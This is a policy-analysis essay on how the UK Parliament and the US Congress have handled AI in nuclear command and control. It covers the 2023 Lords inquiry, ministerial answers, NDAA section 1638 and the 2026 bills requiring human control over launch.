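The Bishop of Coventry asked whether the use of AI in nuclear command needed regulation. Both witnesses favoured some regulation but doubted that states would agree to it. King said that binding treaties were becoming harder to achieve, and that people had good reason to fear that nobody could verify or enforce one on this subject. He still wanted the nuclear-armed states to negotiate. He said that even a non-binding agreement could lower the risk and build confidence if all of them accepted it, especially if they also promised not to interfere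 with one another's command systems. He suggested that the five nuclear-armed members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) could make such a commitment at its 2026 review conference, but said he would not be overly optimistic.

Johnson explained why verification is difficult. Nuclear weapons need fissile material, a physical substance that inspectors can look for and monitor, though not easily. An inspector could see the sensors on an autonomous vehicle but not the algorithm behind them, and a smart weapon may look exactly like a dumb one that runs different software. Private companies also hold much of the expertise in AI, so any negotiation would have to include more parties than the states that signed the NPT.

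Johnson had more hope for rules about conduct. States could start to stigmatise cyber attacks on nuclear command systems, for instance, without waiting for a treaty. At home, a government could require that humans supervise any AI in nuclear command and be able to intervene. It could also settle in advance who would be responsible if the system made a mistake, which he considered very likely. He wanted backups as well, and was sceptical of "graceful degradation", the hope that an AI system will go on working reasonably well in situations it has never seen. A nuclear crisis would be full of such situations. He suggested that regulations could ban autonomous launch and attacks on command systems or the satellites that feed them. He also explained to the peers the arguments for and against a bill then before the US Congress.

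Baroness Hodgson ended the session by asking each witness for one recommendation to the British government. King wanted Britain to work with other nuclear-armed states on practical ways to reduce risk, including human control over launch. Johnson asked for practical guidance on AI in nuclear command, a use he said the Ministry of Defence was considering, according to its own AI strategy. He found the strategy more aspirational than operational and wanted the ministry to explain how such uses would fit with what he called Britain's "AI-free nuclear pledge". The phrase "AI-free" was a slip, because Britain had promised human political control, which allows a good deal of AI.

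### A recommendation wider than the evidence

The committee published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, on 1 December 2023. In paragraph 161 it urged the government to "lead international efforts to achieve a prohibition", with no exceptions, on "the use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications". The committee also presented this to the public as one of its four main proposals in the UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023).

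Neither Johnson nor King had asked Britain to seek such a broad ban. King had spoken of human control over launch, and Johnson's suggestions included rules for using AI in nuclear command, which would be unnecessary if states used no AI there.

The committee warned that using AI in nuclear command might set off arms races, or make states more likely to use nuclear weapons in a crisis, whether deliberately or by accident. Shorter decision times might raise tension and cause misunderstandings. An attacker might hack an AI tool or tamper with its training data, and people might treat its output as fact when it was only a statistical correlation. It accepted, however, that AI could make nuclear command more effective. In the later debate Lisvane gave examples, including better detection of attacks and easier comparison of intelligence from different sources.

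Some of this came almost word for word from a witness at another session. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, that witness had warned that AI might shorten the time for decisions and lead to "increased tensions, miscommunication and misunderstanding", particularly between nuclear-armed states. The committee used the same three nouns in the same order. Evidence did shape the report, but the peers took from it an argument about what might happen, without measurements or cases to support it.

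As Lin's conditions would suggest, the reasons are strongest against AI that assesses warnings or recommends a response, and much weaker against software that predicts when a radio will fail. They also apply less to Britain's submarine force than to American or Russian forces, which include missiles in silos. The case for a British campaign rests mainly on what other countries might do with AI, and Britain can influence that only by persuading them.

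Lisvane later described the recommendation more narrowly than the committee had worded it. In an interview with Army Technology, he accepted that intelligence gathered with AI may feed into political and military decisions, particularly in a period of tension, but he objected to "consigning decisions to artificial intelligence". This position is reasonable and easier to defend than a total ban, but a diplomat negotiating the prohibition would need to know which of the two the committee meant.

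### The government's reply

The government replied in February 2024 with the Ministry of Defence's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords AI*, which dealt with nuclear command in one paragraph of three sentences. The ministry repeated its public commitment to keep human political control of British nuclear weapons at all times, "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", and said that Britain was encouraging other nuclear states to make a similar commitment. It also described Britain as a leader in international work to reduce the risk of nuclear conflict and promised to keep promoting dialogue about strategic risks from AI.

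The word "prohibition" does not appear in the paragraph. When the committee asked for official definitions of autonomous weapons, the ministry answered that it did not agree and did not intend to adopt any. On nuclear command, however, it did not say whether it agreed with the committee. It accepted part of the diplomatic role the committee proposed, but worked for a different goal. The inquiry cannot have produced the ministry's promise, because Johnson had already mentioned it to the committee in June 2023 as part of the ministry's AI strategy.

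The ministry did not explain why it preferred this goal to a ban, but its reply on autonomous weapons suggests one possible reason. It argued there that hostile states would use legal instruments to hold back responsible countries while ignoring the rules themselves. For nuclear command, the same argument would be that Britain might give up useful tools under a ban while Russia secretly kept its own. King's doubts about verification support this argument. But other states could break a promise of human control just as secretly, so the difficulty of checking does not explain why ministers were willing to ask for that promise but not a ban. A better explanation may be that the promise hardly restricts Britain, since it permits any use of AI that leaves the final decision to a politician.

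The table applies the competing positions to four possible uses of AI. The entries are inferences from the wording, and a minister or committee member might read some of them differently.

| Use of AI | The committee's wording | Lisvane's explanation | The government's promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding to launch | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Recommending a nuclear response to the prime minister | Forbidden | Unclear | Allowed |
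| Sorting intelligence that reaches the prime minister in a crisis | Forbidden if done within nuclear command | Allowed | Allowed |
| Protecting command networks from hackers | Forbidden | Probably allowed | Allowed |

All three positions rule out the dead hand. They differ on decision support, which could leave a prime minister with full political control but dependent on a machine for the facts. King's condition that a leader needs accurate information and time applies here, and the government's nuclear commitment includes no promise about either.

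In the same document, the ministry made more detailed commitments about other weapons. It promised meaningful human control of AI-enabled military systems throughout their lifecycle, with trained people exercising judgement from design and testing to use. It also agreed that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. These general promises may well cover nuclear systems, since the ministry made no exception for them. If they do, ministers could remove much of the uncertainty by saying so.

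Two other exchanges in the response are relevant to nuclear command. The committee wanted the government to avoid using autonomous weapons in ways that could unintentionally raise the risk of escalation. The ministry mentioned research and expert consultations on how AI might cause miscommunication and inadvertent escalation at times of tension, but gave no findings.

The committee also warned that ministers must not use secrecy to avoid accountability, and pointed out that Parliament has established ways of handling sensitive material. The ministry replied that it had given the committee closed briefings and would share suitable information about classified programmes through appropriate mechanisms. It did not say whether any briefing had covered nuclear command. A closed briefing can help a committee write a better report, but the public and most members of Parliament cannot judge what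 ministers disclosed.

The inquiry did get results on less sensitive matters. After the committee asked for more openness, the ministry published the minutes of all six meetings its AI ethics panel had held, along with the panel's membership and terms of reference.

### The Lords debate of 19 April 2024

The Lords debated the report on a Friday afternoon, on a motion to "take note" of it. This kind of motion lets members discuss a report without committing the House or the government to anything in it. Sixteen people spoke, including the minister, and six mentioned nuclear weapons.

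Lisvane gave the government's response qualified approval. He told the House of Lords that ministers accepted human control in nuclear command but did not commit to removing AI from it entirely. Given the "potentially apocalyptic consequences", he thought they should at least lead international efforts to prohibit AI's use there.

No other speaker pressed for that ban. Lord Hamilton, who had sat on the committee, shared Lisvane's worry about leaving nuclear weapons to machines, and said Britain must keep some human control whatever other countries did. Lord Stevens of Birmingham agreed that nuclear weapons must remain under human control, and advised anyone who doubted it to look up Stanislav Petrov. But his main concern was that Parliament should not treat nuclear weapons as a model for regulating every military use of AI. Viscount Waverley wanted international conventions to keep the use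 of nuclear weapons always under human command, supported by emergency communication channels.

The Earl of Erroll was less certain whether AI would help or do harm. He recalled a time when faulty sensors had suggested an attack on the United States until someone noticed that the picture did not look right. He said an AI system might have spotted the fault sooner or might have done the opposite, so a person had to be able to intervene. The 1979 false alarm caused by a training tape supports his caution.

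These peers were all defending human control, which the government had already promised. Stevens presented human control as the committee's position, although the committee had asked for more. This made it easier for the Earl of Minto to reply for the Ministry of Defence. He referred to "autonomous nuclear weapons", a much narrower subject than AI in nuclear command, and called on all other nuclear states to match Britain's commitment to human political control. He did not say whether Britain would seek a prohibition, or why it would not.

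Other members of the committee focused on different issues. Lord Browne, despite his interest in nuclear risk, spoke about the missing definition of autonomous weapons. Lord Clement-Jones ended with several questions for the minister, none about nuclear command. Baroness Anderson of Stoke-on-Trent, who spoke for Labour less than three months before it won the general election, did not raise nuclear command either. Lisvane ended by saying that he and the minister would have to agree to disagree on some issues, at least for now.

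### Why the Commons did not take it up

The House of Commons held its own inquiry into military AI, run at first by a sub-committee of its Defence Committee. To avoid duplicating the Lords' work, the sub-committee invited no evidence on whether armed forces can use AI safely and accountably, particularly to deliver lethal force. It held its hearings in February and March 2024. Its last witnesses were the same minister, senior official and general who had appeared before the Lords the previous September.

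The July 2024 election interrupted the inquiry, and the new House of Commons Defence Committee finished it. Its report, *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025), concentrates on whether Britain can develop and deploy military AI, and covers topics such as data, skills and procurement. The committee had access to someone who had thought about AI and nuclear escalation, because its specialist adviser was Kenneth Payne, whose war games with language models made headlines a year later.

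The Lords committee no longer existed and the government had not answered one of its questions, so there was less reason than usual for another committee with limited time to avoid duplicating its work. Lord Mitchell had foreseen part of the problem and had pushed during the inquiry for a formal mechanism to keep the report up to date. In the April debate he complained that the government had ignored the request. A permanent committee such as the Defence Committee could have called ministers back and asked them directly whether they rejected the prohibition.

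### Lord West's question

Individual members could still ask the question themselves. A member of either House can submit a written question with very little effort, and a minister replies in writing on the public record. But the member cannot press the minister on a vague answer, as a committee can press a witness, and has to submit another question instead.

On 11 February 2025, Lord West of Spithead, a former head of the Royal Navy, asked what work was under way, and by whom, to integrate AI into nuclear command, control and communications, which he listed as separate items. He also asked whether the government had commissioned research to identify and manage high-risk uses of AI. Lord Coaker, a defence minister in the new Labour government, answered nine days later in the Ministry of Defence's *Nuclear Weapons* (2025).

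Coaker was firm that only the prime minister can authorise the use of British nuclear weapons, and that the government will maintain human political control of them regardless of any use of AI in its strategic systems. The second statement was almost unchanged from the Conservative government's response a year earlier, so the policy had survived the change of government. Together, the two statements rule out giving a machine the authority to launch, or allowing an officer to launch on a machine's advice without the prime minister's authority.

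Coaker also confirmed that research was under way to identify, understand and reduce the risks of AI in "sensitive applications". This partly answered West's last question, though he did not say who had commissioned the research or whether any of it dealt with nuclear systems.

Coaker declined to answer the rest, citing a long-standing policy of not discussing detailed nuclear command and control. The public therefore still does not know whether anyone is integrating AI into British nuclear command, or which of West's three categories it might affect. The phrase "any use of AI" does not settle the question, because ministers could truthfully say it whether there were many uses or none. Coaker also did not explain what human political control requires, and Lin's automated chain, with a leader saying yes or no at the end, would seem to satisfy it.

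The UK Defence Journal headline *Britain confirms AI will not be given access to nukes* overstated Coaker's answer. He had confirmed who would authorise nuclear use, but had not ruled out AI in the systems that warn the prime minister, present options or carry the order.

Ministers have a good reason to keep some of this secret. Naming the software in a warning system would help anyone who wanted to deceive it, and deception was one of King's main concerns. But ministers can explain their policy without revealing the equipment. The Biden administration's 2022 promise included "informing" a decision without describing any system. A British minister could similarly say whether a person must assess a warning before it reaches the prime minister. West did not ask about this, and a future question might work better if it focused on the rule and left out the technology.

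### Later questions and the debates of 2026

Luke Pollard, another defence minister, gave much the same assurances on 14 May 2025 in the Ministry of Defence's *Nuclear Weapons* (2025), and declined to give details, saying they would prejudice the capability. On 2 March 2026, in the Ministry of Defence's *Nuclear Weapons* (2026), he answered a question about what steps the minister was taking on safeguards for AI in the continuous at-sea deterrent, the practice of always having a nuclear-armed submarine on patrol. He repeated the wording of May 2025 almost exactly, saying that research into the risks was under way, routine operations met the highest standards, and human political control would continue. He did not identify any steps beyond the research.

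Pollard changed one phrase, replacing Coaker's "any use" of AI in strategic systems with "any potential application". The word "potential" is at most weak evidence that the armed forces were not yet using AI there, since it is a single adjective in a standard reply.

Pollard said more about AI in choosing and attacking targets generally. In a February 2026 reply to a member from the Ministry of Defence (2026), he said that AI could improve several stages of targeting by processing information faster and more accurately. So ministers will describe the possible benefits of AI in decisions about conventional weapons, at least in general terms, but will not say which steps in nuclear command they would consider suitable for it.

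British policy on "our nuclear weapons" may also leave out American nuclear bombs that British aircraft could carry. Britain is buying 12 F-35A aircraft and joining a NATO mission in which allied aircraft can carry these bombs. Coaker explained in March 2026, in the Ministry of Defence's *Armed Forces* (2026), that the bombs remain under US custody and control. He was not answering a question about AI, but on a plain reading, the British promise does not apply to another country's weapons, or to how AI might inform an American decision to release them to a British aircraft. An MP who wanted a promise covering every nuclear weapon British forces might carry would have to ask about the American bombs separately.

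Peers returned to AI on 5 June 2026, in a debate on its effects on society that the Archbishop of Canterbury had secured. Baroness Helic, a Conservative, argued that autonomous weapons might mark a threshold as significant as the arrival of nuclear arms, according to the UK Defence Journal's *Autonomous weapons an Oppenheimer moment peer warns* (2026). She pointed out that autonomous weapons are cheap and hard to contain, and pressed the government on international controls. She was using nuclear weapons as a comparison, not asking how Britain commands its own.

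On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of Commons select committees. It is one of the few settings where members can question the prime minister, the only person who can authorise a British nuclear launch, at length. Burnham spoke about AI that might build better AI without people, and said that humans must always retain control over AI systems. Nuclear command does not appear in the government's account (10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*), in the Associated Press report carried as WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), or in LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*.

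Burnham did announce a diplomatic effort that could include the Lords' recommendation. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wants its members to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety that November. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states belong to the G20, so Britain could use the presidency to raise AI in nuclear command with most of them. One of the six is the United States, whose president has dismissed the need for international guardrails on AI.

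## How the United States Congress reached its first law, 2018 to 2025

Congress has written a policy on AI and nuclear weapons into law, which the British Parliament has not done. President Biden signed it in December 2024, more than six years after Congress created an expert commission on AI. The members who pressed hardest for a law had proposed a ban on spending, but Congress passed a one-sentence statement of policy. It covers fewer steps than the Pentagon had already promised to keep under human control.

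### An expert commission and a Pentagon promise

In August 2018, Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence through the defence law for fiscal year 2019. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was vice-chairman. The Cipher Brief, an online national security publication, reported that the commissioners studied the risks of military AI at home and abroad, including its effect on escalation. They expected AI to make warfare generally faster and more automated.

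In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) made five recommendations on AI-enabled and autonomous weapons. In the first, it urged the government to "clearly and publicly affirm existing U.S. policy that only human beings can authorize" the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek similar commitments from Russia and China.

The word "existing" shows that the commissioners thought the rule was already in force and only needed to be stated. Their rule was narrow. It covered only who authorises a strike, so a president who authorised one because faulty software had reported an attack would have complied with it.

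The Biden administration made the public statement in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. It went further than the commission had asked, promising to keep a human in the loop for the steps that inform the president's decisions as well. The promise also covered decisions to "terminate" nuclear use, which matters because an order to stop has to pass through the same damaged networks as an order to fire. In February 2023 the State Department urged other governments to adopt much the same rule.

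A new president can replace a posture review without consulting Congress, so members who wanted the promise to last had a reason to put it in a statute.

### What the 2023 bill would have forbidden

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a bill in the House on 26 April 2023, with Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, and Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican, as his main partners. Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Senate version on 1 May with Elizabeth Warren, Jeff Merkley and Bernie Sanders. The American Institute of Physics' science policy service lists 20 Democrats and five Republicans as co-sponsors of the House bill. The Senate version had no Republican sponsors at first.

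The *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* would have barred officials from spending federal money "to use an autonomous weapons system that is not subject to meaningful human control" to launch a nuclear weapon or to select or engage targets for a launch.

The sponsors took their definition of an autonomous weapons system from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on such weapons. The directive defines it as a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The sponsors defined meaningful human control as human control over the selection and engagement of targets, and over the time, location and manner of use.

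These definitions make the bill both wider and narrower than its title suggests. The ban does not mention artificial intelligence, so it could have covered an automatic launcher built from old electrical switches. But it applied only to weapons systems, and software that rates missile warnings is not a weapons system. If AI had mistaken the 1979 training tape for a Soviet attack and passed the alarm to the president, the ban would not have applied.

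The bill's definition of control is also weaker than it sounds. "Time" means when the weapon is used, and the definition does not require that the person have accurate information or enough time to think. The president at the end of Lin's automated chain would arguably control everything the definition lists.

A lawyer could argue that the ban does not cover even the dead hand, the bill's clearest target. A machine that sends a launch order to missiles with targets already programmed engages those targets, but it is less clear that it selects them. The sponsors plainly meant to cover such a machine, and they added a clause stating the sense of Congress that AI should not make any decision to launch. But that clause only expresses an opinion, so it could not have filled a gap in the ban.

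The ban applied to money spent to *use* such a system. Read literally, it would have let the Pentagon research, buy and install one, as long as nobody used it for either forbidden purpose. A cautious official might have stopped earlier, because the section's heading refers to money to "deploy" nuclear weapons with these systems.

The bill tied its definition to the directive as it stood on the day the bill became law, so the Pentagon could not have loosened the ban later by rewriting its own policy. That drafting looks shrewd in hindsight because in June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026).

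The bill would have given legal force to the 2022 posture review's promise about launching weapons, but it contained nothing enforceable about the information that reaches the president. The sponsors quoted the full promise, including the word "informing", only in the bill's introductory findings. James Johnson was therefore only partly right when he told the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee that the bill would codify the review.

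### Why the bill failed, and Lieu's second attempt

Congress never enacted the 2023 bill, though some news summaries describe it as a law. AIP lists no action in the House after Lieu introduced it. BillTrack50's page on the Senate version shows it in committee from its first day until 3 January 2025, when that Congress ended and all unfinished bills expired. The House version had gone to more than one committee, so it could stall in any of them.

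In its tracker of technology legislation, Tech Policy Press correctly lists the bill's status as introduced, but its summary uses the present tense to describe how the bill "prevents" AI from making launch decisions and "bans" federal funding. Someone who read only the summary could mistake the bill for a law.

Lieu also tried to add a requirement for human control to that year's National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy law. The choice makes sense because Congress passes an NDAA every year, while most standalone bills never become law. Basumallik and colleagues cite the precedent of the Nunn-Lugar programme for securing and dismantling former Soviet weapons, which also began as a proposed amendment to the defence bill.

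Kasperowicz reported for Fox News, in *Lawmakers rattled by AI-launched nukes, demand ‘human control’ in defense policy bill*, that Lieu's amendment had support from both parties and that senior officers said they already followed the principle. AI advisers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had told Fox News that they wanted AI to assess data faster and offer options, with people making the final tactical decisions.

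If officers already followed the rule, a statute would have had no immediate effect. It would have mattered later, under a commander or president who disagreed with the rule. But the amendment did not become law either. In December 2024 Congress passed what campaigners who had worked on the issue described as the first such law.

### The argument over a statutory ban

Six weeks after Markey introduced the bill, Johnson summarised the arguments for and against it for the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee. Its supporters argued that a launch decision requires judgement and discretion, which AI lacks, and that a human must bear legal and moral responsibility for it. They also thought that rivals would quickly copy any American move towards automated launch, so a ban would help prevent an arms race.

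Supporters also argued that a dead hand could not follow the rules of war, which require an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid excessive harm. But a president could also order a strike that broke those rules. Human control would make someone accountable for the strike, but it would not make it lawful.

Johnson described three objections.

**Deterrence.** The bill's ban did not cover data processing, but opponents complained that it would hold back efforts to process data faster across the nuclear forces, because of an exaggerated fear that machines would behave like Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. The ban would have removed the option of automatic retaliation, which is of little use to a country whose submarines can survive an attack and fire later, though it might help if an enemy hoped to kill everyone entitled to give the order.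 The survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz also suggest that removing this option may weaken deterrence somewhat. However, the United States gave up even pre-delegating launch authority to trusted officers.

The bill would have allowed most uses of AI in warning and briefing, although opponents feared that the president would lose the minutes AI might save there. It was less clear whether the bill would have allowed software that helps assemble a strike plan, because the ban mentions selecting targets. Such software would probably have met the bill's test of human control if an officer approved the selection. A sentence exempting these tools would have removed the doubt.

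The bill's sponsors had quoted the commission's advice to seek similar commitments from Russia and China. Johnson said that this aim appeared to be failing, since neither country seemed to be holding back. He also found it a reasonable and persuasive objection that the United States, by ruling out AI in its own nuclear systems, would give up its means of drawing them into talks.

This argument is the most interesting of the three, but the United States had largely given away the bargaining chip it depends on. In the 2022 posture review, the United States promised human involvement in launch decisions without asking for anything in return. A statute would have made that promise harder to withdraw, but it would have reduced American leverage only if Moscow and Beijing believed that a president might withdraw it. A president who threatened to withdraw the promise might also have started the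 arms race that supporters of the ban feared.

Johnson again overstated the bill's reach, since American officials could still have offered to limit AI in early warning or planning. His evidence about Russia and China concerned AI in command systems generally and did not show that either country was automating launch.

Later events test the objection only weakly. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) linked the policy of requiring human action to the positions of both Biden and China. So China moved towards the American position although the United States had no automated launch system to trade away. But a declaration is easy to make, nobody can verify it, and this example is not evidence about Russia.

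All three objections are stronger against the House of Lords committee's proposed prohibition, because it would rule out faster warning analysis and most of what a negotiator might offer to limit.

### From "in the loop" to "positive human actions"

In 2024 the House of Representatives tried a milder approach. Section 1627 of its defence bill for fiscal year 2025 declared it national policy to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions on nuclear use. The wording came almost word for word from the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. It did not mention AI, so it would have applied to any kind of automation.

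The Senate's version of the defence bill had no equivalent (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2024). Negotiators from the two chambers kept the House's idea but rewrote it as section 1638. The House passed the compromise bill by 281 votes to 140 and the Senate by 85 to 14. Members were voting on an $895 billion defence bill, so the results are very weak evidence of what they thought of one sentence on AI. President Biden signed the *Servicemember Quality of Life Improvement and National Defense Authorization Act* on 23 December 2024, 11 days before Markey's bill died.

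AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces the clause in its entry *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*. The clause opens with a sense of Congress that AI could help protect strategic communications and early-warning networks, make planning more efficient and improve computer models of how weapons work. Congress added that the armed forces must take particular care not to make the country's most critical strategic assets easier to compromise.

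Under the statement of policy, the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", whether by affecting how weapons function, by interfering with the checks that confirm an order is genuine, or by weakening "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" to use nuclear weapons.

| Text | Type | Steps it covers | What happened |
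|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 Nuclear Posture Review | Executive policy | Informing and executing the president's decisions | Biden's Pentagon adopted it |
| 2023 bill | Funding prohibition | Launching, and selecting or engaging targets | Died in committee |
| House defence bill, section 1627 | Statement of policy | Informing and executing the president's decisions | Negotiators rewrote it |
| Final law, section 1638 | Statement of policy | Executing the president's decisions, checking orders, and the working of weapons | In force since 23 December 2024 |

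Careful writers already use "in the loop" to mean that a person must take a positive action, so the change to "positive human actions" matters less than it might seem. The new phrase is, if anything, clearer, because it would exclude a machine that launches unless an officer stops it in time. Some people might describe such a machine as having a human in the loop.

The more important change is that section 1638 dropped the word "informing". The House's sentence would have made it national policy to keep a person involved in the critical steps of informing the president about an attack. In section 1638, the human action comes after the president has decided. Lin's automated chain would comply with the statute's principle as long as people carried out the president's order.

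The negotiators may have dropped the word because they wanted AI in those earlier steps, which would fit their praise for its use in planning. They may also have worried that a literal reading would require a person at every point where computers already handle sensor data. Either way, the law does not cover the stage where Lin, Messmer and the House of Lords witnesses saw the more realistic danger.

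Unlike earlier texts, Section 1638 mentions the validation of orders, which extends the policy to the step at which crews authenticate a launch message. An AI tool that confirmed identities or routed messages could make a false order look genuine, and the officers who then turned their keys would still be taking positive human action. The president's promise of a human in the loop would not obviously have addressed that problem.

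### A ban on spending and a statement of policy

A funding prohibition forbids officials to spend public money for a stated purpose. Officials who spend it anyway break the Antideficiency Act, the general law against spending money that Congress has not provided, and can face discipline or, if the breach is deliberate, prosecution. The prohibition works before any launch, when a programme manager asks the department's lawyers whether a contract is legal. A launch takes minutes, which is too little time for a court to step in.

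A statement of policy has no such mechanism. If the Pentagon adopted software that weakened a nuclear safeguard, officials would be acting against declared national policy, but section 1638 provides no penalty and cuts off no money. The word "should" also weakens the duty. In practice, the Pentagon judges whether a particular use of AI compromises a safeguard.

Congress does restrict funding to control nuclear policy when members feel strongly enough. The House bill that included the sentence about a human in the loop also barred the Pentagon from spending money to lower the alert level of the ICBMs or to deploy fewer than 400 of them. The final law kept the 400-missile minimum. Congress therefore gave stronger legal protection to the missiles that put a president under pressure to decide quickly than to human control over the decision.

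Congress also had weaker forms of pressure. In the same law, it restricted the Air Force secretary's travel budget until he submitted an overdue plan for loading more warheads onto ICBMs. Section 1637, immediately before the AI clause, required reports on whether the Pentagon was following the advice of a commission on nuclear strategy. The House text called for annual reports for five years, with reasons for each recommendation that officials rejected.

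Section 1638 requires no report. A classified annual list of the AI tools in nuclear command, with the person responsible for each, would have taken little effort and given the armed services committees something to check. The law instead reduced reporting slightly, by making a regular report on nuclear weapons plans, which also covers the command and control system, due every two years rather than every year.

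The statement still has some value. President Trump took office four weeks after Biden signed it, and he could discard Biden's posture review but not a statute. Members of Congress can cite it at hearings and ask generals whether a particular tool complies. An administration that wanted automatic launch would have to ask Congress to change the policy or defy it openly. But hardly anyone proposes automatic launch, and the statement does much less to limit the use of AI in warning and advice, which officials have said they want.

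### Who claims credit for the clause

Encode, an American advocacy group that campaigns for safeguards on AI, claims in its press release *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it helped to develop key parts of section 1638 and led the coalition that lobbied for it. Encode says the coalition included former defence officials, AI safety researchers, arms control experts and former staff of the National Security Council, and worked with staff of both armed services committees. Encode names Markey, Lieu and Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, as the clause's champions in Congress.

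Lobbying groups have good reason to exaggerate their part in a success, and the text only partly supports Encode's account. The House's sentence came from the posture review, so nobody needed to invent it. Outside influence is more likely in the passages on AI itself, which appeared only in the final version, but the public record does not show who drafted them. If the coalition helped with the rewriting, it also took part in the process that dropped the word "informing".

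Encode also overstates what the clause does. Section 1638 was the first American law on AI in nuclear command, as Encode's vice-president Sunny Gandhi said, but Encode calls it the first policy, and the executive had published one two years earlier. Encode says that the measure "ensures" human control of the final authorisation, but Congress used the weaker words "should not". Encode also describes the clause as allowing AI in early-warning capabilities, but Congress praised AI for improving the *security* of early-warning networks, which could mean only defending them against hackers.

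The Center for AI Policy, another advocacy group, went further in *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*, summarising section 1638 as a direction that nuclear weapons "must remain under meaningful human control". That phrase comes from the failed bill of 2023 and is not in section 1638. The difference matters to anyone who wants Congress to do more, because a member who believes the law already requires meaningful human control has little reason to vote for another law.

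### What Strategic Command has told Congress

The officers who would use these systems have said more about their aims than their plans. General Anthony Cotton told the Senate that AI would "accelerate" human decisions with a human in the loop, but he did not specify at which steps between detection and launch AI would speed up decisions or a human would be involved.

A general could truthfully use "accelerate" to mean either that the warning teams work faster, which could leave the president more time to think, or that the whole process moves faster, which could leave him less.

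Cotton's stated limit uses the phrase that negotiators had removed from the defence bill. If he meant it in the sense of the 2022 posture review, the limit might cover more than the statute does. It might also cover only the act of launching. Senators could find out which he meant without asking about secret equipment. They could ask whether an officer must assess the raw data before telling the president that an attack is under way, and whether the president could see the options that software had left out.

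### The defence law for fiscal year 2026

A year after section 1638, Congress passed a defence law with nearly two dozen provisions on AI, according to Basumallik and colleagues. They describe the major ones in detail, and the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) covers a longer selection. None of the provisions in either account is specifically about nuclear command, but several would, as written, apply to software used there.

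The most direct provision is section 1512, which requires a security policy for all AI and machine-learning systems in the Pentagon. The policy must address data poisoning and unauthorised access, among other risks. Christopher King had raised data poisoning with the House of Lords in 2023. Section 1513 adds security requirements for companies that develop or host military AI.

Section 1533 requires a Pentagon team to write a common framework for assessing AI models and to use it on every major system by January 2028. But a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. Basumallik and colleagues worry that this could leave out powerful tools with few users. In nuclear command, for example, a program that helped a few dozen officers grade missile warnings or prepare strike options could fall below the threshold.

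Section 1535 creates an AI Futures Steering Committee, led by the deputy defence secretary and the second most senior officer in the armed forces. It must prepare for systems more advanced than any that exist, including artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at any mental task. According to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*, the committee must examine how commanders would keep oversight of their missions and how people could override AI by technical or other means. Those questions apply to Strategic Command as much as to any other headquarters.

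The committee's report is due by 31 January 2027, but Basumallik and colleagues are unsure how much it will achieve. The law provides no staff or budget and requires only one meeting every three months. In March 2026, Senator Jim Banks wrote to the defence secretary to ask for a briefing on the plans for the committee. The Pentagon had until 1 April to set it up, but by the end of June there was no public sign that it had done so.

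In section 1061, Congress also required the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 30 days if it waives the reviews of autonomous weapons that Directive 3000.09 normally requires. The unclassified notice must give the Pentagon's reasons, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last. Section 1638 has no similar reporting requirement. The directive itself requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is looser than the control over targets, time and place in the 2023 bill.

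Section 1509 restricts money for the Pentagon's project to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the armed services until the department provides a framework for guiding its investments and measuring progress. The project is relevant here because Kimball warned about conventional and nuclear command systems becoming entangled, but this condition does not require officials to keep the two apart.

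How much these provisions achieve will depend on officials who are under orders to move quickly. In a January 2026 strategy memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (AI that does not quite do what its users intend). He was writing about military AI in general, but the memo shows why some members did not want to leave nuclear safeguards to the Pentagon's judgement. Two months later, the *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) from Senator Slotkin's office set out a proposal to prohibit the use of AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

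## The 2026 bills in Congress and what their wording would forbid

Between March and June 2026, senators introduced four bills that would each ban some use of AI in launching nuclear weapons. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put its own ban into its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2027. These texts would impose outright prohibitions, whereas Section 1638, the 2024 statement of policy, only declares what the Pentagon should avoid. Some of them cover the decision to launch and others cover carrying out that decision or choosing the targets, so a system that one text forbids may be lawful under another.

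### Why the subject came back

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require companies selling it AI to accept "any lawful use" of their models. In *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a report for the Arms Control Association, Liang (2026) took the order to mean that the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

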